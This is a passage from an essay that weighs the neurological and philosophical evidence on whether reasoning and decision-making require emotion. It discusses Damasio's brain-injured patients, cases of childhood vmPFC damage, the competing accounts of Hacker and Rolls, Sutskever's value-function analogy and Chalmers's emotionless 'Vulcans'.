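Even if all four claims were true, the conclusion would go beyond them, because the patients had relied on emotion all their lives and then lost it. A man who goes blind at 40 can't cross the road safely the next morning, but it doesn't follow that crossing a road requires sight. He may learn to use a cane, and people blind from birth cross roads every day.

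### Three different conclusions

"Deciding needs emotion" can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence.

The modest reading is that emotion helps people choose. To support it, researchers need only show that some people choose worse because an emotion has changed. SM, who lost her fear of snakes and strangers when she lost her amygdalae, is good evidence of this.

A stronger reading is that no human being can choose well without emotion. Evidence for this would have to come from people who have no emotion at all, and a single such person who managed their life sensibly would refute it. Nobody has described a clear case of a person without emotion, whether they chose well or badly.

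The boldest reading of the popular argument is that nothing can reason at all without emotion. The patients' cases don't support this, whether or not they had any emotion left. If they had none and still passed tests of logic, arithmetic and moral reasoning, then those kinds of reasoning can go on without emotion, at least at the moment of reasoning. If they had some left, their cases don't show what reasoning without emotion would be like.

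Damasio does not defend it. He writes that the use of reasoning strategies "probably depends, to a considerable extent," on being able to feel, but he denies that feelings decide for us. His view falls somewhere between the modest and the stronger reading.

### Faulty signals and missing signals

If a person's emotions are faulty, their bad decisions may come from following those emotions, and losing them altogether might have done less harm.

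Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman with the missed mortgage payments has to choose financial advisers. By reasoning alone she would pick an honest one seven times in ten, and before her brain injury her gut feelings raised that to nine. After the injury her gut feelings favour flatterers, and she always follows them, so she picks an honest adviser only four times in ten. With no gut feelings at all she would still have scored seven, so losing the useful feelings explains only two of the five lost good choices. The other three were lost because she followed misleading feelings. An observer who saw only the drop from nine to four might attribute all of it to lost emotion.

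No one has measured such figures in patients, but some results suggest that misplaced emotion causes part of the impairment. The veterans with frontal wounds did worse than others on emotional arguments but about as well on neutral ones. People who keep returning to a deck that used to pay may still be attracted to it.

Damasio accepts that emotion can mislead healthy people too. Patients are more willing to have a treatment if they hear that 90% of those treated are alive five years later than if they hear that 10% are dead, and doctors respond the same way. He suspects that the feelings aroused by the word "dead" cause this difference.

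Defenders of the popular argument can reasonably reply that the patients may have lacked one particular response, the warning that comes before a risky choice, whatever else they felt. Patients who played the Iowa Gambling Task did not sweat before choosing from the bad decks, whereas healthy players did. This narrower claim of absence is far more plausible, but it limits the conclusion to one kind of emotional response and one kind of choice. Since people with pure autonomic failure play the task normally, the missing warning would also have to be one inside the brain.

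### One injury, several losses

A single lesion can also damage emotion and thinking separately. Schneider and Koenigs describe the functions that vmPFC damage impairs, from empathy to memory, as interrelated, so some of the impairments may depend on others. But the claim that damaged emotion causes the other impairments still needs an argument.

Damasio reports that poor decisions and flat emotion also occur together after damage to the right-hemisphere cortex that represents the body, or to a set of structures that includes the amygdala. This would be odd if two unrelated abilities merely happened to sit side by side in the vmPFC. On his account, all these areas share a role in emotion.

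This is a better argument than the one from Elliot alone, but the two extra sites do not support it equally. Many of the right-hemisphere patients don't know that they are paralysed. A judge who believes he can walk will make bad plans about going back to work, and the false belief explains those plans without reference to emotion. The amygdala evidence is more persuasive because SM's mistakes closely match her loss of fear.

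In the regret experiment, patients with lateral orbital damage felt little regret but chose well, while those with vmPFC damage felt ordinary regret but chose badly. Although the groups were tiny and regret is a response to an outcome rather than a guide to the choice, a simple link between weaker emotion and worse decisions would not produce this pattern.

### Injury in early childhood

Elliot was in his thirties when the tumour damaged his brain. By then he had spent decades feeling embarrassed, proud, guilty and afraid, and learning from it. His excellent answers about moral problems may have depended on those lessons. If so, patients injured as adults can't show how someone reasons without emotion, even if their injuries had removed all of it, because they still have what they learned from it. People injured before they could learn much are a better comparison.

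Such people are very rare. Damasio describes a boy whom Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield studied in Canada. He had been a normal child until an accident at 16 destroyed his frontal cortex on both sides. After that, his social development stopped and his behaviour got worse. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (1990) describes two adults with prefrontal damage on both sides from early in life. Tests designed for children showed that their social and moral development had stopped at an immature stage.

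In 1999 the Iowa team described two more people, whose injuries dated from infancy. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her, and by 14 she was living in the first of several treatment centres. She stole, lied and hit people, and never expressed guilt. Surgeons had removed a frontal tumour from the other, a man, when he was three months old. He drifted after leaving school, ran up debts, stole in clumsy ways and sometimes attacked people. Both had grown up in stable homes with well-educated parents, and their siblings were doing well.

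The two patients scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory and language, as Elliot had, but they differed from him on moral problems. Elliot reasoned near the top of the five-stage scale, whereas they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They also thought of few solutions to social problems. In the Iowa Gambling Task they behaved like patients injured as adults. They stuck to the bad decks and did not sweat before choosing from them, though a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. The researchers added that the more than 25 patients they had studied who were injured as adults generally did not steal or attack anyone.

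Later work with a larger group found the same difference in moral judgement. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports an experiment by Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues, who recruited people whose vmPFC was damaged before the age of 17. The researchers used 50 short scenarios, some of which offered a selfish benefit at someone else's expense, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. People with early damage approved of these selfish acts more often than any other group, especially if they were injured before the age of five. Those injured as adults rejected such acts about as firmly as healthy people.

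When asked about lying to save other people from harm, the patients with early damage answered as everyone else did. They seem to have appreciated other people's welfare but given it too little weight against their own. The researchers suggest that the vmPFC helps children learn that selfish acts are unpleasant from feedback, such as another child crying when they grab a toy. People who lose the region as adults would already have learned this.

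That explanation would give emotion a large role in acquiring values and a smaller one in applying them. It would also weaken the objection to the boldest reading that a man can work through a moral problem without much feeling, because he may be using principles he could not have acquired without it.

But the cases of childhood injury don't show what life without emotion is like. The woman's moods changed quickly and often didn't suit the occasion, and the man, though usually neutral, had brief explosions of anger. Both also did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. The man's injury was on the right side only and mostly outside the vmPFC, so the two cases don't involve the same kind of damage.

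An injury in infancy can also affect more than the injured area. Children usually recover from brain damage better than adults, but *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests why the vmPFC is an exception. Distant parts of the brain may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally. If so, early damage alters a large network and impairs more than emotion. The paper also considers a second explanation, that adults compensate with what they learned while the region was intact. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

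### Bodily change or concern

How much emotion the patients lost depends partly on what counts as emotion. Damasio's definition includes an evaluation, but he sees the essence of emotion as "the collection of changes in body state". By this definition, a person whose palms stay dry when she sees pictures of mutilated bodies has had less of an emotion, whatever she says or does about them.

The Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker argues in *The Conceptual Framework for the Investigation of Emotions* that this definition gets the concept wrong. He distinguishes the *perturbations* of an emotion, such as a pounding heart or a blush, from the lasting *attitude*. A man may fear that inflation will rise, or stay grateful all his life for a favour, without sweating whenever he thinks of it. Someone terrified of heights may never feel his pulse race on a cliff because he stays away from cliffs. The strength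 of his fear shows in the trouble he takes to avoid them, which a sensor on his hand would not detect.

Hacker also distinguishes the cause of an emotion from its object. A noise in the night may make a woman afraid of a burglar. The noise causes her fear, but its object is the burglar, not her pulse. She can have good or bad reasons for her fear, but not for her pulse rate. For the same reason, Hacker thinks, a bodily reaction cannot tell us what is good or bad. We are indignant because an act is unjust, and a flush counts as a flush of anger only because we are already indignant.

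On this account, weak skin responses are poor evidence of whether a patient has emotions. Better evidence is what she cares about, why, and what she does about it over time. By this standard, many patients with vmPFC damage clearly have emotions. They resent unfairness, mind losing money and like some paintings more than others.

Elliot is a harder case. Hacker writes that someone who doesn't respond fittingly to a tragedy lacks the proper feeling, and that this is a sign of not caring. Elliot told the story of his ruin calmly, and he dropped his jobs and marriages as well as his plans. Judged by his conduct over years, he may have lost more than his skin responses alone suggest. So the broader definition makes a total absence of emotion less likely across the patients as a group, but it doesn't rule it out for every patient.

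Hacker proposes that the injury damages the capacity to care, or to go on caring, about goals. That would weaken both emotion and the pursuit of goals, since people don't have feelings about, or pursue, things they don't care about. Emotion and decision-making would then fail together without either causing the other. A failure to go on caring fits Elliot fairly well, because he took up each venture with enthusiasm and then lost interest. A general loss of caring fits the patients in the squeezing task less well, because they worked as hard as anyone for their own reward and made less effort only when the reward went to a stranger.

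Hacker's criticism is stronger against Damasio's definition of emotion than against his theory. Damasio could stop calling bodily changes "emotions" and still hold that a tight stomach steers people away from bad options. The tight stomach could be a useful warning even though it isn't what makes those options bad. Whether the body gives such warnings is a question for experiments.

Defining emotion as bodily change doesn't support the popular argument either. By that definition, people with pure autonomic failure come closest to having no emotion, and they do well at the gambling task.

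### Emotion and reasoning as separate routes

Damasio treats emotion as part of reasoning. In his account, the lower parts of the brain that regulate the body also help to produce our most abstract decisions, so damage to emotion should impair reasoning.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Edmund Rolls, the neuroscientist behind the touch-screen reversal game, keeps the two further apart. He defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. A reward is anything a person or animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape. For example, winning money makes someone happy. If expected winnings don't come, she will be angry if she can do something about it and sad if she can't. When a threat passes, she feels relief.

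On this theory there are several ways to arrive at an action:

- **By value.** The orbital cortex works out how rewarding something is, the anterior cingulate learns which action will get it, and an emotional state links the two.
- **By habit.** After enough practice the basal ganglia produce the action directly, with little emotion.
- **By reasoning.** Other systems work out a strategy explicitly, and they may choose a different goal from the one emotion favours.

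Fear might lead the woman with the bank letter to hide it in a drawer, while reasoning leads her to ring the bank. Damage to the valuing route would leave her with the other two routes, so emotion would be an important source of goals but not necessary for having them. A patient who follows a written daily list, as Macmillan's patient did, seems to manage in roughly this way.

Rolls counts an action as a habit if it continues after the reward has lost its appeal. By that test, the patients with vmPFC damage who kept choosing a food they were tired of acted as if out of habit. Damage to the valuing route should produce this behavior.

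Rolls's theory has more trouble explaining the gambling patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If reasoning offers a separate route to action, it should have stopped them. Rolls could answer that an old preference the patients can't unlearn still outweighs what they know. But then reasoning, though separate, can't always control what people do, and in everyday life that comes close to what Damasio says.

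Rolls also doubts the measurements behind much of the dispute. Sweating and freezing are reflex-like responses that an animal can learn to produce at a signal without having any goal, so he considers them a poor model of human emotion. He points out that amygdala damage impairs some of these responses but hardly changes people's feelings.

| Account | What an emotion is | People with vmPFC damage |
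|---|---|---|
| Damasio | Changes in body and brain that follow the evaluation of something | Weak responses to pictures and before risky choices, normal ones to loud noises |
| Hacker | Concern about something, for reasons, which shows in conduct over time | Resentments, likes and regrets, but often goals that don't last |
| Rolls | A state that a reward or punisher produces by arriving, stopping or failing to arrive | Strong reactions to losses, but values that guide action poorly |

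None of these definitions makes the patients emotionless as a group.

### Machines

Monbiot also concluded from Damasio's lecture that computers "will never be able to think like human beings". The patients can't show this, because they lost part of a brain that had developed with emotion, and a computer never had such a brain.

In November 2025 the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, about a man who "felt no emotion" after a stroke or accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever named no patient. The story most resembles Elliot's, except that Elliot had a tumour, sometimes got angry, and was reported to agonise over restaurants and paperwork rather than socks. The same day, a commentator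 on an online forum asked whether the man's loss of emotion was complete or only severe, and whether the injury had spared everything else. Elliot's loss was incomplete, and whether his injury spared everything else is still disputed.

Sutskever compared emotion to a *value function*. A program that learns from rewards may get no feedback until it finishes a long task. A value function estimates, partway through, how much reward is likely to follow. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows before checkmate that something went wrong. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into people to adjust a signal of this kind. The analogy is reasonable and close to Damasio's idea of a marker that tags an option early. But Sutskever also told Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. If emotion is like that, it makes choosing faster,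 and the story of the socks supports only the claim that emotion helps.

### Imagined minds without feeling

No injury has produced a clear case of a person without emotion, so philosophers have imagined one. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes "Vulcans", conscious beings who see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans there do have emotions and have learned to control them. Chalmers knows of no human like this. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of pleasant feelings.

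Chalmers uses Vulcans to ask whether a being without such feelings matters morally, and he thinks it would matter about as much as a human does. His claim that a Vulcan could have goals is more relevant to the argument about decisions. A Vulcan might judge that science is important and work to advance it without enjoying the work or its success. He notes that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's systems for wanting from its systems for liking, and argue that either can operate without the other. If he is right, some possible minds could make choices without felt emotion, even if human minds can't.

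Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, rejects much of this. He thinks that to feel a desire for something is to feel pleased at the thought of having it, or displeased at the thought of not having it, so a Vulcan would feel no desires. On his view, nothing could go well or badly for such a being, so it would have no moral status of its own. Chalmers reports another argument from Smithies, based on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and gets no pleasure from it. Smithies says the man has no good reason to do this, and that without feeling, no one has a good reason to do anything. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan, unlike this man, acts for ends it judges to be worthwhile.

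Willem van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, imagines someone more like a patient. An illness leaves a woman named Constanze conscious, but her experiences are, on balance, neither good nor bad for her. He argues that she still matters morally, because we would wrong her if we could easily cure her but didn't.

These arguments rest on judgements about invented cases, so evidence from patients can't easily settle them. Habib's professor acted a little as Chalmers imagines a Vulcan would, doing things only because he ought to and without any liking for them. He did very little, which might suggest that judgement alone is a weak motive, but his strokes had also damaged the circuits that start action. Smithies would object to using the professor as an example. Smithies warns that people who picture Vulcans tend to think of patients with depression or similar disorders,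 whose capacity for feeling is reduced but not gone.
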